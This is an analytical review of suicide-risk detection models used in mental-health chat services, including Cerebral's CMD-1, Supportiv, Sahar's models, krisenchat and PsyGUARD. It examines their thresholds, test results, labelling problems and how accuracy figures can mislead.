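To set the threshold, they had to decide how much worse it is to miss a crisis than to raise a false alarm. They asked six people, including clinicians, business leaders and data scientists, how many false alarms they would read to avoid missing one crisis. After a discussion the group settled on 20. If a false alarm costs 1, a missed crisis costs 20 and *p* is the probability that a message is a crisis, the expected costs are:

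Flagging the message: (1 − *p*) × 1

Leaving it unflagged: *p* × 20

Flagging has the lower expected loss when 20*p* is greater than 1 − *p*, which means *p* is above 1/21 (about 0.048). For a message with a 10% chance of being a crisis, the expected loss is 0.9 if the software flags it and 2 if it doesn't, so the software should flag it. At a 3% chance, the expected loss is 0.97 with a flag and 0.6 without one, so it should not.

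This formula assumes that the probabilities are accurate, so that about 5% of messages scored at 0.05 are crises, but CMD-1's scores were less reliable than that. Swaminathan and colleagues looked for the threshold with the lowest weighted total of missed crises and false alarms, and report using 0.01, well below 0.048. They do not explain the difference. The model's scores on the test messages may have been too extreme, so that more than 1% of messages scored at 0.01 were crises. With accurate probabilities, a threshold of 0.01 would mean that missing a crisis was as bad as 99 false alarms.

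In *Using NLP to Detect Mental Health Crises* (2024), published by Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI, Swaminathan says the clinical teams who use a model should choose its cutoff, not the people who build it. The paper lists no patients among the six people consulted. The ratio of 20 to 1 suits Cerebral, where a false alarm does little harm because a specialist looks at the message before anyone contacts the patient.

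### The October 2022 test

On the 481 test messages, CMD-1 caught 99% of the crises, but its specificity was only 12%. It flagged about 440 of the messages, and 35% of those flags were correct, compared with 33% if it had flagged every message.

The results in live use were much better. Patients sent 102,471 messages in October 2022, and the published figures imply roughly these counts:

| | Crisis | No crisis | Total |
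|---|---|---|---|
| Stopped by the word filter | 4 | 92,672 | 92,676 |
| Scored but not flagged | 13 | about 9,000 | about 9,010 |
| Flagged | 516 | about 270 | about 780 |

Specialists therefore saw about 25 flags a day. The positive predictive value was 66%, ranging from 48% to 85% by day. The model caught 516 of the 529 known crises that reached it, a sensitivity of 97.5%. Counting the four that the filter stopped, the whole system caught 96.8%. The paper is inconsistent on this point, as one of its tables lists 28 crises stopped by the filter, which would reduce the figure to 92.6%. The published specificity of 97% covers only messages that passed the filter. For all messages it was over 99%, since the filter had removed most of the routine ones.

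The developers tested only one subgroup separately, patients aged 18 to 21. Sensitivity was again about 98%, but the group had only about 40 crises, so the true figure could plausibly be as low as 87%.

Swaminathan and colleagues think the live results were better because the non-crisis messages were easier. Many of the test messages came from the week before a crisis, when a patient may write bleakly without being in immediate trouble. In live use, the non-crisis messages were mostly ones like "Thanks for helping me meet with someone". This explanation is plausible, but some of the paper's figures are inconsistent. Half of the non-crisis messages in the live test reportedly scored above 0.019. With a threshold of 0.01, the software should have flagged more than half of them, yet it flagged about 3%. Either the live threshold was higher than 0.01 or the reported scores come from a different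 set of messages.

The paper's check on its explanation is also puzzling. In live use, the model ranked a random crisis message above a random non-crisis one 98% of the time. This fell to 82% when the researchers randomly removed non-crisis messages to match the proportion of crisis messages in the earlier test. Random removal should leave the figure about the same on average.

### Waiting times before and after

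In the live test, the daily median time between a patient sending a message and a specialist reviewing it was 8 to 13 minutes. Nearly all of that time passed before the flag appeared, and specialists usually reviewed it within a minute of its appearing. Before CMD-1, an internal analysis found that responses to chat messages took over nine hours on average. Stanford HAI rounds these figures to a fall from 10 hours to under 10 minutes.

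The two figures are hard to compare because the earlier one is an average and the later one is a median. If staff answered nine messages in 10 minutes each and the tenth after 90 hours, the average would be more than nine hours and the median would be 10 minutes, which are the two published figures. The earlier figure also seems to cover chat messages of every kind, while the later one covers only messages that CMD-1 flagged. The 17 crises that CMD-1 is known to have missed have no flag time, so they cannot have lengthened the median. The later figure measures the time only until a specialist presses a button, and the paper does not report how long patients then waited for contact.

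A before-and-after comparison cannot rule out other causes, such as more staff or a change in how the crisis team worked. Still, CMD-1 probably caused much of the fall in response time for the messages it flagged. It moved them from the general queue to a specialist within about ten minutes, and the paper describes no other change that would do this. The size of the effect is uncertain. Cerebral could estimate it by running CMD-1 on messages from the months before launch and checking how long staff took to reply to the ones it flagged.

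The medians may also hide some long waits. Cerebral has said its crisis team monitored the internal crisis channel around the clock on weekdays but for only 12 hours a day at weekends. If the same hours applied to CMD-1's flags in October 2022, a message sent late on Saturday could have waited until morning with little effect on that day's median. The paper has no data on whether faster review reduced suicide attempts or hospital admissions and leaves that question to future work.

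It is unclear whether Cerebral still uses CMD-1. Stanford HAI described the system in the present tense in January 2024, and Cerebral was still in business in March 2026, when HLTH (2026) reported on its acquisition of Inflow, an app for people with ADHD. Cerebral's research page sets out the company's principles for AI, including clinician oversight, but does not mention CMD-1.

### Supportiv: a moderator in the conversation

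Cerebral's specialists see a message only after a person or software has flagged it. Supportiv, a US company that runs anonymous group chats, has a human moderator present throughout each chat. Users describe their problem and join up to four others with similar ones. The moderators are trained in peer support and crisis procedures but are not clinicians. *Effectiveness of Hybrid AI and Human Suicide Detection Within Digital Peer Support* (2026) covers 169,181 chats from 2024. Everyone who wrote the study is a current or former Supportiv employee, and they acknowledge that independent validation would strengthen it.

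Supportiv's software uses RoBERTa, a language model that developers can adapt to classify text. The company trained it on expert-labelled peer-support messages, giving priority to messages the model classified with the least confidence. When the software flags a message, the moderator decides whether to start a safety check, which begins with "Do you want to kill yourself right now?" If the answer is unclear, the moderator asks whether the user can commit to staying safe for the next 24 hours. Moderators can also start the check without a flag.

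Supportiv uses the answers to classify a user's suicidal thoughts as "active" if the user says yes or will not commit to staying safe, and as "passive" if the user has talked about suicide but denies wanting to act. The Columbia scale counts thoughts of killing oneself as active even without any intent to act. Someone who plans to act next week could truthfully answer "no" to a question about right now, and Supportiv might then record the thoughts as passive.

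Moderators classified 8,929 cases as passive and 5,472 as active. Together these made up 3.2% of the 449,946 user visits. The study also describes this as the share of chats, but each chat has several participants, so the true share of chats could be as high as 8.5%.

All 5,472 people in the active group received a referral, because the answers that put a user in the group also trigger the referral. The software moves the user out of the chat to a page with links to crisis lines and emergency services. On average, this happened about four minutes after the moderator's last safety question, although the times varied widely. The study does not report how many people used the links or received help.

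To evaluate the software, the researchers compared its flags with the moderators' decisions to start the safety check:

| | Moderator started the check | Moderator did not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software flagged | 12,602 | 14,735 | 27,337 |
| Software did not flag | 1,799 | 140,666 | 142,465 |

Assuming the moderators' decisions were correct, the software had a sensitivity of 87.5%, a specificity of 90.5% and a positive predictive value of 46.1%. The study emphasises that the software and the moderators agreed in 90.3% of cases, but software that never flagged anyone would have agreed with them in 91.5%. The 1,799 cases in the lower left of the table are more informative, since they show that moderators found one in eight of the cases they identified without the software's help.

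The researchers also had GPT-4o mini, a general-purpose language model from OpenAI, check the moderators' classifications. They report that disagreements were rare and that a clinical expert reviewed them, but they give no numbers. The moderators' judgement remained the final label.

In 81% of active cases and 78% of passive ones, the software's flag came before the moderator's first safety question. In active cases the gap averaged 71 seconds. The study concludes that the software detects suicidal thoughts faster than people do, but the gap includes the time a moderator needs to read the conversation and type a question, so the moderator may have noticed the same message just as quickly. To find out whether flags speed up the response, Supportiv would need to compare chats in which moderators see the flags with similar chats in which they do not. The study acknowledges that it cannot separate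 the effects of the software and the moderators.

It also reports that users' mood improved during the chats. For example, depression scores fell by 26% among those with passive suicidal thoughts. GPT-4o mini produced these scores from the users' messages. The analysis left out everyone with active suicidal thoughts because the referral interrupted their chats.

### False flags and unflagged messages

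Human review works well against false flags. Cerebral's specialists dismissed about 270 in a month, usually within a minute each, and none of those patients needed contact from the crisis team. Supportiv's moderators handled far more false flags, since over half of the software's flags led to no safety check. Reviewers can still make mistakes, and later studies of alerts suggest that they may come to accept or dismiss flags too readily, but they can at least read the message and judge it.

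A reviewer who sees only flagged messages cannot correct a missed one. Both companies reduce this problem by having other people read the unflagged messages. At Supportiv, the moderator follows the whole chat. At Cerebral, support staff must pass any crisis they find to the specialists, which is how the company learned of the 17 that CMD-1 missed. Four had got past the word filter because its list did not include expressions they used, such as "tired of being alive" and "not exist". These patients still depended on the slower route that CMD-1 was meant to improve on.

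Both companies' tests also assume that this second group of readers missed nothing. If CMD-1 and the support staff overlooked the same message, the test counted it as correctly unflagged. If Supportiv's software and moderator both missed a case, it is among the 140,666 chats in the lower right of the table. If 1% of those chats contained suicidal thoughts that both missed, the software's sensitivity would fall from 87.5% to about 80%.

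The flags may make such cases harder to find. Supportiv's moderators, like Crisis Text Line's volunteers, may ask about suicide less often when the software has raised no alarm. Support staff at Cerebral may also read less carefully if they expect CMD-1 to have caught the crises already. Neither company has published measurements of these effects.

A service can look for missed cases by having specialists read a random sample of unflagged messages, but the sample has to be large when crises are rare. CMD-1 left about 101,700 messages unflagged in October 2022. If a specialist read a random 1,000 of them and found no crises, the true rate could still be as high as about 3 in 1,000 (at 95% confidence, by a common statistical rule). CMD-1 could then have missed up to about 305 crises that month, and its sensitivity could be as low as 63%. To lower that limit to about 10 missed crises, the specialist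 would have to read about 30,000 messages without finding one.

Staff would have less work if they first sampled the messages most likely to be misses. About 9,010 messages passed the word filter but scored below the threshold, and these included 13 of the 17 known misses. A random thousand of them would contain one or two of the 13 on average, whereas a random thousand of all unflagged messages would probably contain none of the 17. Staff could also start from each crisis in the log and read the patient's earlier messages for signs that CMD-1 had missed, much as the developers did to find training examples. That search would leave out patients whose crises the company never learned of.

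## Sahar and krisenchat: predicting risk from chat conversations

Cerebral's software scores one message at a time. In a live chat, signs of danger can emerge over dozens of messages, and the most important one may come half an hour in. Researchers have built models that process whole conversations from Sahar, an Israeli online support service, and krisenchat, the German chat service for young people. They tested all the models on past chats, and none of their studies reports showing counsellors a score during a live chat.

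Sahar offers anonymous support in Hebrew and Arabic 24 hours a day. Its *Supporting Victims of Anxiety and Trauma in Israel* reports 64,000 chats in 2025 and 465 active volunteers. Volunteers often have several chats open at once, while therapists on each shift follow the conversations and advise the volunteers. After each chat, the volunteer writes a summary and records a risk level. *CARE* (Astrin, Segal and colleagues, 2026) lists the levels as no risk, general suicide risk and immediate suicide risk, which is for people who may act at any moment.

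### Imminent danger among people with suicidal thoughts

In *Predicting imminent suicide risk in a crisis hotline chat using machine learning*, Levi-Belz, Grimland and colleagues (December 2025) examined what separates people in imminent danger from people who have suicidal thoughts but are not about to act. They used 3,309 Sahar chats from January 2019 to August 2023, of which 2,997 were general-risk and 312 imminent-risk. Every chat in the sample involved suicidal thoughts, so the model only had to detect imminent danger.

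The researchers defined imminent risk as a high probability of a suicide attempt within hours or days. They counted a chat as imminent if the volunteer and an on-call supervisor, a licensed mental health professional, decided together during the chat to involve the police or the online child protection bureau. Typically, the person had written that they were on their way to a bridge or had just taken pills. Like the label in Low and colleagues' study of Crisis Text Line, this one records a staff decision, not what the person went on to do.

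Three clinical psychologists checked the labels by rereading 600 chats, 200 from each of Sahar's three levels, without seeing what the volunteers had recorded. Their agreement with the volunteers, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.73, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. With three groups of equal size, this corresponds to agreement on about 82% of the chats and disagreement on about 108 of them. The psychologists could still have inferred some labels, because the transcript of an escalated chat may include the volunteer asking for an address.

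The model used a lexicon of phrases that psychologists had sorted into 38 categories. Software counted how often phrases from each category appeared in each chat, and these counts were the model's inputs. Some categories followed the Columbia scale. Others came from the interpersonal theory of suicide, in which people become more able to act on suicidal thoughts as they get used to pain and lose their fear of death. A third group described the suicide crisis syndrome, an acute state that includes agitation, loss of control over one's thoughts and a feeling of being trapped. A logistic regression, the same type of model that Cerebral used, then gave each category a weight.

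The model's AUC (area under the curve) was 68.8%, meaning it had a 68.8% chance of scoring a random imminent-risk chat above a random general-risk one. Guessing would give 50%. At the chosen threshold, the model caught 49.2% of imminent-risk chats (its sensitivity), and 46.7% of the chats it flagged were imminent-risk (its positive predictive value). At these rates, it would catch about 154 of the 312 imminent-risk chats, miss about 158 and raise about 175 false alarms, assuming the test chats had the same mix as the full sample.

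In everyday use, fewer of the flags would probably be correct, because imminent chats may be rarer than in the test data. By those counts, only 6% of general-risk chats raised a false alarm, and a model that did this well at one threshold would normally have an AUC of at least 72%. The test data may therefore have contained a larger share of imminent chats than the full sample, which may itself contain too many. Astrin and colleagues count 5,163 Hebrew chats with any suicide risk over almost the same years. If the study's 312 imminent chats were the only ones in that period, they made up 6% of such chats, compared with 9% in the study. Levi-Belz and colleagues call the performance moderate and advise caution in interpreting the factors behind it.

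### The factors that separated the two groups

The study gives each factor's weight as an odds ratio. A ratio above 1 means that more language of that kind was associated with imminent rather than general risk, and a ratio below 1 means the reverse. If a chat has a 10% chance of involving imminent risk, the odds are 1 to 9. Multiplying those odds by 1.77, the largest ratio in the study, raises the chance to about 16%.

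| Pointed to imminent risk | Odds ratio | Pointed to general risk | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suicidal thoughts with a plan and intent | 1.77 | Absenteeism | 0.67 |
| Other suicidal thoughts | 1.30 | Depressive symptoms | 0.81 |
| Tolerance of pain | 1.21 | Irritability | 0.82 |
| Rigid thinking | 1.19 | Sexual harassment | 0.82 |
| Loneliness | 1.16 | Emotional pain | 0.87 |
| Deliberate self-harm | 1.14 | Feeling like a burden | 0.88 |
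| Impulsivity | 1.08 | | |

Everyone in the sample had suicidal thoughts. People who wrote at length about depression or emotional pain were more often describing long-term suffering, while people in immediate danger wrote about what they were about to do or had just done. The right-hand side therefore does not mean that depression protects people.

The strongest factor is partly circular. When someone at Sahar discloses a plan, the volunteer usually brings in the supervisor, who may call the police, and that call makes the chat "imminent" in the data. The model has therefore partly learned the service's own procedure. Levi-Belz and colleagues acknowledge this and find it more noteworthy that suicidal thoughts without a plan also predicted imminent risk, since these do not routinely lead to a rescue. But a worried volunteer probably asks more questions about suicide, and the answers would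 contain more of the phrases that the software counts.

The researchers also suggest that such models could help identify people at risk who do not disclose suicidal thoughts. They cannot test this with their data, because staff had already identified every case in the sample.

### Long chats and partial chats

Language models can use word order and context, which phrase counts ignore, but earlier ones could process only a limited amount of text. In *Detecting Suicide Risk in Online Counseling Services*, Bialer, Izmaylov and colleagues (2022) set out to address the shortage of models for languages with few digital resources, such as Hebrew. Their model used only the help-seeker's side of a Sahar chat and could process up to 512 tokens (words or parts of words), so it missed part of any longer exchange.

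A later model for the same service, SR-BERT, gets around the limit with two layers. The first converts each message separately into a list of numbers and adds a marker for who wrote it. The second processes the sequence of lists, so the limit applies to each message rather than the whole chat. Because the input includes both sides of the conversation, the model can use the counsellor's question to interpret a reply of "yes". During training, the developers hid most of the sentences in a chat and had the model estimate from the rest how often certain risk categories came up, which gave it practice with incomplete conversations.

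SR-BERT first separates chats with any suicide risk from the rest, and a second model then separates imminent from general risk. Prof. Kobi Gal of Ben-Gurion University presents this two-stage design as a way to cope with sparse and unbalanced data. Sahar's volunteers had labelled about 17,000 chats, only 172 of them as imminent risk.

The developers did test predictions from partial conversations. They gave the models the first 20%, 40%, 60% and 80% of the messages in each chat, and then all of them. Their published scores imply that the test set contained 23 imminent chats, with results roughly as follows (the counts for the first fifth are the likeliest reading of a combined score):

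| Training | After the first fifth of the messages | After the whole chat |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 1 of 23 caught, 4 false alarms | 9 of 23 caught, 12 false alarms |
| Rebalanced, with altered copies of imminent chats | 10 of 23 caught, 26 false alarms | 14 of 23 caught, 21 false alarms |

The standard version looks weak but usable on whole chats. It identified almost nobody at risk early in the chat, when a warning would be most useful. The rebalanced version did far better at that stage, but some of the gain may be due to chance because the developers compared several training methods on very few cases.

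Indirect language also made early detection harder. The developers repeated the test for any suicide risk on chats with no explicit suicide terms. SR-BERT scored about 27 out of 100 after a fifth of the messages and about 53 at the end, on a measure that gives extra weight to sensitivity.

An expert reviewed 20 misclassified imminent-risk chats and found that the errors mainly involved short chats in which the person abruptly disconnected. For imminent risk, the model scored 70 for male users and 48 for female users on the same scale. The developers treat this gap as a sign of bias, but with 23 cases, a few different results could change either score. *Explainable AI for suicide risk detection*, by Grimland, Liberman and colleagues, examines gender and age differences in a larger set of 17,564 past Sahar chats.

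### How a score changes during a chat

Levi-Belz and colleagues also fitted separate models at several points through the chats. Suicidal thoughts with a plan and intent were already the strongest factor a quarter of the way in. Self-harm and impulsivity became informative at about 40%, and rigid thinking at about 55%. In a chat of average length (37 minutes), those points come after roughly 9, 15 and 20 minutes. They report the weight of each factor over time but not how many imminent-risk chats the model would have caught at each point.

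The chat below is invented. The software recalculates the score after every message and raises a flag at 0.50.

| Minute | Event | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | A man writes that he has argued with his father and cannot sleep | 0.05 |
| 12 | He writes that he sees no way out | 0.20 |
| 19 | The volunteer asks about suicide, and he says he thinks about it | 0.45 |
| 24 | He says he has a plan for tonight | 0.80 |
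| 25 | The volunteer brings in the supervisor | 0.80 |
| 31 | The volunteer asks where he is so that the police can find him | 0.95 |
| 37 | The chat ends | 0.95 |

A test on the finished transcript would use the final score of 0.95 and count the case as a success. In live use, the flag would have appeared at minute 24, triggered by the same message that led the volunteer to call the supervisor. It would have helped only if the volunteer was busy in another chat and had not read that message. The last rise in the score came from the staff's response. A model that processes both sides of the conversation can learn to associate such responses with imminent risk.

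A more useful test would record when the software first flagged a chat and when staff decided to escalate it, and would count a case as caught only if the flag came first. It would also have to cover chats that were never escalated, since an early flag might have changed what staff did. The published Sahar studies do not include such a test.

Testing on finished transcripts can also understate false alarms, because software that recalculates its score throughout a chat has many chances to cross the threshold by mistake. If each check had a 6% false-alarm rate and a chat had five independent checks, about 27% of harmless chats would raise at least one flag. Successive checks share most of their text, so the real figure would be between 6% and 27%.

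Measuring progress as a percentage of the chat creates another difficulty, because nobody knows during a live chat when it will end. The first fifth of an average imminent-risk chat at Sahar is about 13 messages, but if the person disconnects after ten messages, the first fifth is only two.

### Suggested replies

Two newer projects on Hebrew counselling chats draft replies for counsellors and do not assign a risk level. Astrin and colleagues built CARE for Sahar by further training a general language model on 800 Hebrew and 800 Arabic chats that the counsellors themselves had rated 4 or 5 out of 5 for effectiveness. CARE drafts each reply from the whole conversation so far. Its drafts used the same type of response as the counsellor's actual reply, such as reflecting a feeling or asking an open question, in 53% of Hebrew cases and 74% of Arabic ones. These figures measure similarity to counsellors'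 replies more than quality, since a different reply could be just as good.

*SAGE* (Aharon, Ben Dayan and colleagues, 2026) handles long exchanges differently, giving its model the five latest messages in full and a numerical summary of the conversation so far. The model predicts which type of response is due, then drafts one. In one example, a man wrote that he sometimes just wanted to end it. A simpler version of the model replied with sympathy and concern, while SAGE's draft also asked whether he intended to die that night. The counsellor would learn more about the danger from his answer than from a risk score.

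A psychologist compared 307 pairs of drafts without knowing which model had written each one, and preferred SAGE's in 50% of cases and the simpler model's in 35%. Aharon and colleagues point out that a test on stored chats cannot show how a suggestion would change the rest of a conversation, and they leave studies with working counsellors for future research.

Sahar has expressed interest in such tools. *During these challenging times, scaling up mental health support in Israel*, an opinion article in eJewishPhilanthropy written after the Hamas attack on Israel in October 2023, lists AI algorithms among the improvements Sahar hoped would help it meet rising demand. SR-BERT's developers leave a study of how it affects volunteers' judgement to future work.

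### The krisenchat classifier

The krisenchat study used labels from people who had not taken part in the chats. *An Explainable Artificial Intelligence Text Classifier for Suicidality Prediction*, by Thomas, Lucht and colleagues (2025), covers 1,348 sessions from late 2021 and early 2022 with users aged 14 to 25. Three trained raters applied the Columbia scale to each session and resolved disagreements through discussion. Several of the researchers work or have worked for krisenchat.

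They sorted the sessions into three classes. "Suicidal ideation" covered a wish to be dead and non-specific thoughts of suicide. "Advanced suicidal engagement" covered a method, intent, preparation or an attempt. All other sessions counted as not suicidal.

Two choices made the sessions easier to classify than everyday chats. The researchers left out sessions that ended early or were too short to judge, which resemble those SR-BERT most often got wrong. They also reviewed the non-suicidal sessions and replaced any that mentioned suicidal thoughts or severe self-harm.

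The model resembles SR-BERT. A multilingual language model converts each message into numbers, a second network processes the messages in order, and the output is a probability for each class. The researchers trained it on 1,011 sessions and tested it on the other 337, repeating some sessions from the rarer classes to make three equal groups. They used complete sessions and did not test predictions from partial ones. The published rates imply roughly these counts:

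| Raters' class | Model: not suicidal | Model: suicidal ideation | Model: advanced engagement | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not suicidal | 140 | 0 | 0 | 140 |
| Suicidal ideation | 3 | 91 | 46 | 140 |
| Advanced engagement | 1 | 38 | 101 | 140 |

The model's overall accuracy was 79%, compared with 61% for an older type of model, and its average AUC was 0.89. It almost never confused a suicidal session with a non-suicidal one. Nearly all of its errors were between the two suicidal classes. It rated a third of the ideation sessions too high and more than a quarter of the advanced sessions too low. A counsellor who has asked about suicide already knows that the thoughts are there and needs help telling these two classes apart, which the model often failed to do.

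In the test, 69% of the sessions that the model placed in the advanced class belonged there. That figure depends on the test groups being of equal size. If krisenchat had three ideation sessions for every advanced one, the same error rates would reduce it to about 42%. Some of the published uncertainty ranges also contain mistakes. For example, the AUC for suicidal ideation is given as 0.85, which falls outside its published range of 0.97 to 0.86.

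Thomas and colleagues recommend recalibrating the model's probabilities before any clinical use. They found that it overestimated the chance that a session was not suicidal. For the two suicidal classes, its low probabilities were too high and its high ones too low. Its results also varied with the random starting point of the training.

These errors also affect the study's estimate of practical value, which it expresses as net benefit:

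Net benefit = (correct flags ÷ all sessions) − (false flags ÷ all sessions) × *p* ÷ (1 − *p*)

Here *p* is the probability at which staff would want a flag. For the advanced class, the researchers considered values from 0.15 to 0.30, which means accepting from about six false alarms per case found down to about two. Within that range, the model did better than flagging everyone or no one. Cerebral's staff were willing to accept 20 false alarms per case found, which is outside that range.

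### What highlighted words tell a counsellor

The krisenchat researchers added SHAP, a method that estimates how much each word contributed to a prediction. SHAP is based on the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a result among the players who produced it. The software hides different combinations of words, reruns the model and averages how much the prediction changes when each word is present.

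For example, using invented probabilities, the model might give a 0.10 probability of advanced engagement when a chat contains neither "I want to die" nor "I have no plan". The first phrase alone raises the probability to 0.50, the second alone lowers it to 0.08, and both together give 0.40.

"I want to die": ½ × [(0.50 − 0.10) + (0.40 − 0.08)] = +0.36

"I have no plan": ½ × [(0.08 − 0.10) + (0.40 − 0.50)] = −0.06

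The two contributions add up to 0.30, the difference between 0.10 and 0.40. In the study's displays, red marks words that raise the probability of a class and blue marks words that lower it. Across the sessions, self-reference, negation, low self-esteem and isolation were linked to suicidal ideation. Advanced engagement was linked to the same features, as well as to absolute terms and frequent mentions of lethal methods and injuries.

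Highlights show which words the model's output depended on, so they can help a counsellor catch a mistake quickly. If the red words come from a song lyric or a message about a friend, the counsellor has a good reason to lower the level. Sensible highlights are much weaker evidence that the level is right, because a model can depend on the right words and still give them too much weight.

The study's example of advanced engagement illustrates the problem. The chat is invented, because the researchers protected users' privacy by not publishing highlights from real ones. In it, a young person wants to die after a break-up but has no specific plan, doubts she would ever have the courage and does not want to hurt her grandmother. By the study's definitions, that seems closer to suicidal ideation. The display emphasises her wish to die, so a counsellor who looked mainly at the red words might accept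 the higher level.

A missing highlight is ambiguous too. In one example, the model gave little importance to a misspelt German phrase for "broke up". Thomas and colleagues first take this as evidence that spelling mistakes do not mislead the model, but later as evidence that it does not fully capture misspelt language. Readers cannot tell from the highlights which interpretation is correct. The researchers also warn that a word's effect depends on its context, so a contribution measured in one chat may not apply in another.

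The study did not test whether highlights help counsellors make better decisions. Even accurate highlights can mark only what someone has written. They cannot show that a young person has already taken something to harm herself if nobody has asked and she hasn't mentioned it.

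## A US tip line and PsyGUARD: sorting conversations into risk levels

The krisenchat model sorted chats into three classes and often confused the two serious ones. Services that act on risk levels need to separate such cases, because a person who has thought about suicide and a person who has just taken an overdose need different responses. The most dangerous level is usually the rarest, so a model has few examples to learn it from, and a good overall score can hide its failures there. (Official guidance in some countries opposes using such levels to decide who gets care, as a later section explains.)

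### SafeUT's four levels

SafeUT, the Utah text service, also runs a tip line that alerts schools to students who may be at risk. In an early study of this kind, Broadbent and colleagues at the University of Utah used 5,992 SafeUT crisis conversations from June 2020 to April 2021, leaving out the tips. SafeUT's counsellors had rated each conversation as low risk (85.3%), moderate risk (9.3%), high risk (3.5%) or emergency referral (2.0%). "Emergency referral" covers contact with a school as well as visits by a mobile crisis team, police or paramedics, so it records what staff did, as Sahar's imminent-risk label does.

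The researchers merged the upper three levels into a "higher risk" group and trained two models to tell it from the low-risk group. One was a logistic regression on words and pairs of words, much like Cerebral's. The other was a neural network based on RoBERTa, the language model that Supportiv also adapted. The researchers gave it practice on 120,000 SafeUT conversations before training it on the labels, and marked each message as the counsellor's or the client's. They tested both models on a tenth of the labelled conversations, with roughly these results (the published rates imply the group sizes and the word model's counts):

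| | Word model | Neural network |
|---|---|---|
| Higher-risk conversations caught, of about 86 | 34 | 54 |
| False alarms, among about 510 low-risk conversations | 11 | 33 |
| Sensitivity | 40% | 62% |
| Positive predictive value | 76% | 60% |
| AUC | 0.88 | 0.90 |

The neural network's percentages and AUC are averages over five training runs, while its counts come from the run the researchers examined more closely. In that run, it caught 20 more people than the word model and raised 22 more false alarms. Much of the difference may come from the threshold. The AUCs show that the two models ranked conversations almost equally well, so with a lower threshold the word model would probably have caught many more people too, but it would also have raised more false alarms.

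Merging the levels makes the misses hard to interpret. The test set contained about 12 emergency referrals, and the neural network missed 32 higher-risk conversations. Broadbent and colleagues do not report how many of the 32 were emergencies, so the model could have caught anywhere from none to all of the emergencies.

### Model errors and doubtful labels

Four reviewers reread the 65 conversations on which the neural network and the counsellor disagreed, and decided the right risk level for each. The model was probably wrong in the conversations where they sided with the counsellor, but a decision in the model's favour makes the counsellor's label doubtful.

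| Disagreement | Reviewers sided with the counsellor | Reviewers sided with the model |
|---|---|---|
| Model rated the risk lower (32) | 17 | 15 |
| Model rated the risk higher (33) | 20 | 13 |

The counts in the second row are uncertain. They come from the paper's table, but according to its text, the reviewers judged only 40% of the 33 to be lower risk, which would swap the 20 and the 13. The reviewers therefore found doubtful labels in either 28 or 35 of the 65 disagreements, about half.

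Some of the counsellors' low ratings look like mistakes. Of the 33 conversations that the model rated higher, 20 included talk of suicide and 12 involved emergency responders, a hospital emergency room or a mobile crisis team. SafeUT's counsellors often talk with several people at once, and Broadbent and colleagues suggest that a busy counsellor may overlook a risk or forget to record it.

Many of the 32 misses are harder to assign to either side. Suicide came up in 24 of them, and 20 ended with the person's original problem resolved. SafeUT tells counsellors to rate the conversation as a whole. If a student starts by writing that she wants to die but leaves half an hour later calm, with a plan for the evening, one person could reasonably rate the danger at its peak and another the danger at the end. Earlier contacts, which only the counsellor may have seen, could explain some of the other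 misses.

Replacing the doubtful labels with the reviewers' decisions would raise the neural network's sensitivity from 63% in this run to about 80%, whichever version of the second row is correct. That figure is biased in the model's favour because the reviewers reread only the disagreements. Their corrections could only help the model, and any danger that both it and the counsellor had missed stayed hidden, as in the tests at Cerebral and Supportiv.

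### PsyGUARD's eleven categories

A model can also classify what a person has disclosed instead of assigning a general risk level. *PsyGUARD* (Qiu, Ma and Lan, 2024) describes a Chinese system that sorts single messages into 11 categories, each with a star rating that is higher for greater risk. Three psychology students labelled 14,800 messages to train and test the system. The messages came from social media and from counselling dialogues, some of which ChatGPT had written. A message could have more than one label.

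For most categories, a chatbot then asks three screening questions:

| Category | Labels in the data | What the chatbot asks about |
|---|---|---|
| Suicide attempt | 118 | No screening: the system informs a counsellor |
| Preparation for suicide | 22 | Arrangements made; method or time; other ways to cope |
| Suicide plan | 155 | Detail of the plan; time and method; access to means |
| Active suicidal thoughts | 1,430 | Low mood; recent thoughts of suicide; past attempts |
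| Passive suicidal thoughts | 1,379 | Wish not to wake up; thoughts without a plan; effect on daily life |
| Self-injury | 160 | Self-harm; handling of emotions; help sought |
| Thoughts of self-injury | 48 | Such thoughts; how hard they are to control; ways to ease them |
| Aggression against others | 315 | Past violence; triggers; ways to control it |
| Aggression against the user | 260 | Violence suffered; its effects; help sought |
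| Exploration of suicide as a topic | 369 | Curiosity; searches for information; effect on mood |
| Unrelated | 10,754 | None |

When the system detects an attempt, it gives the user the number of a free 24-hour helpline and informs a professional counsellor, who takes over. Otherwise, GPT-4o, another OpenAI language model, asks the user the screening questions in conversation. A second instruction then has the model act as a counselling supervisor and score the suicide risk from 0 (none) to 5 (urgent). The researchers require professional supervision throughout, but the written procedure doesn't specify a score at which the system must inform a counsellor. Someone with a plan and the means to carry it out might therefore talk to a chatbot before a counsellor.

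Recognising attempts is therefore important, but Qiu and colleagues list missed attempts among the system's common errors. Their classifier labelled one user's account of having jumped from a building as a plan, and a message about surviving an overdose as unrelated to suicide. The best models chose the right category for about 92% of the test messages. Labelling every message "unrelated" would have been right for about 73%, because about that share were unrelated. When each category counted equally, the best models found only about 70% of the messages on average. The test set contained about two examples of preparation for suicide, too few to measure how well the models recognise it.

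The labelling rules place conditional threats, such as "If you leave me, I'll kill myself", under aggression against others, on the grounds that the speaker does not really want to die. A single message is poor evidence for that. The chatbot's questions for this category are all about violence, so a person who meant the threat might never be asked about suicide.

The researchers also tried the system on messages from Liaohuixiaotian, a counselling program inside the Chinese app WeChat. It was 95.2% accurate at detecting suicidal thoughts in 1,000 randomly chosen messages, making 48 mistakes when judged against experts' labels. The paper does not report how many of the messages contained suicidal thoughts, or how many of the mistakes were misses rather than false alarms, so the accuracy figure is as hard to judge as Crisis Text Line's 90.2%.

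The researchers report that 90% of the system's suggested responses were good enough to adopt, but this result is based on only 20 messages. If each message produced one suggestion, 18 were good enough, and the true rate could plausibly be from 68% to 99%. Adoption also does not show that a response was safe or helped the user.

### How 98% accuracy can miss every crisis

Suppose a service has 1,000 conversations: 700 low risk, 200 moderate, 80 high and 20 crisis. A model rates every crisis conversation as low risk and all the others correctly.

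| True level | Rated low | Rated moderate | Rated high | Rated crisis | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low (700) | 700 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100% |
| Moderate (200) | 0 | 200 | 0 | 0 | 100% |
| High (80) | 0 | 0 | 80 | 0 | 100% |
| Crisis (20) | 20 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0% |

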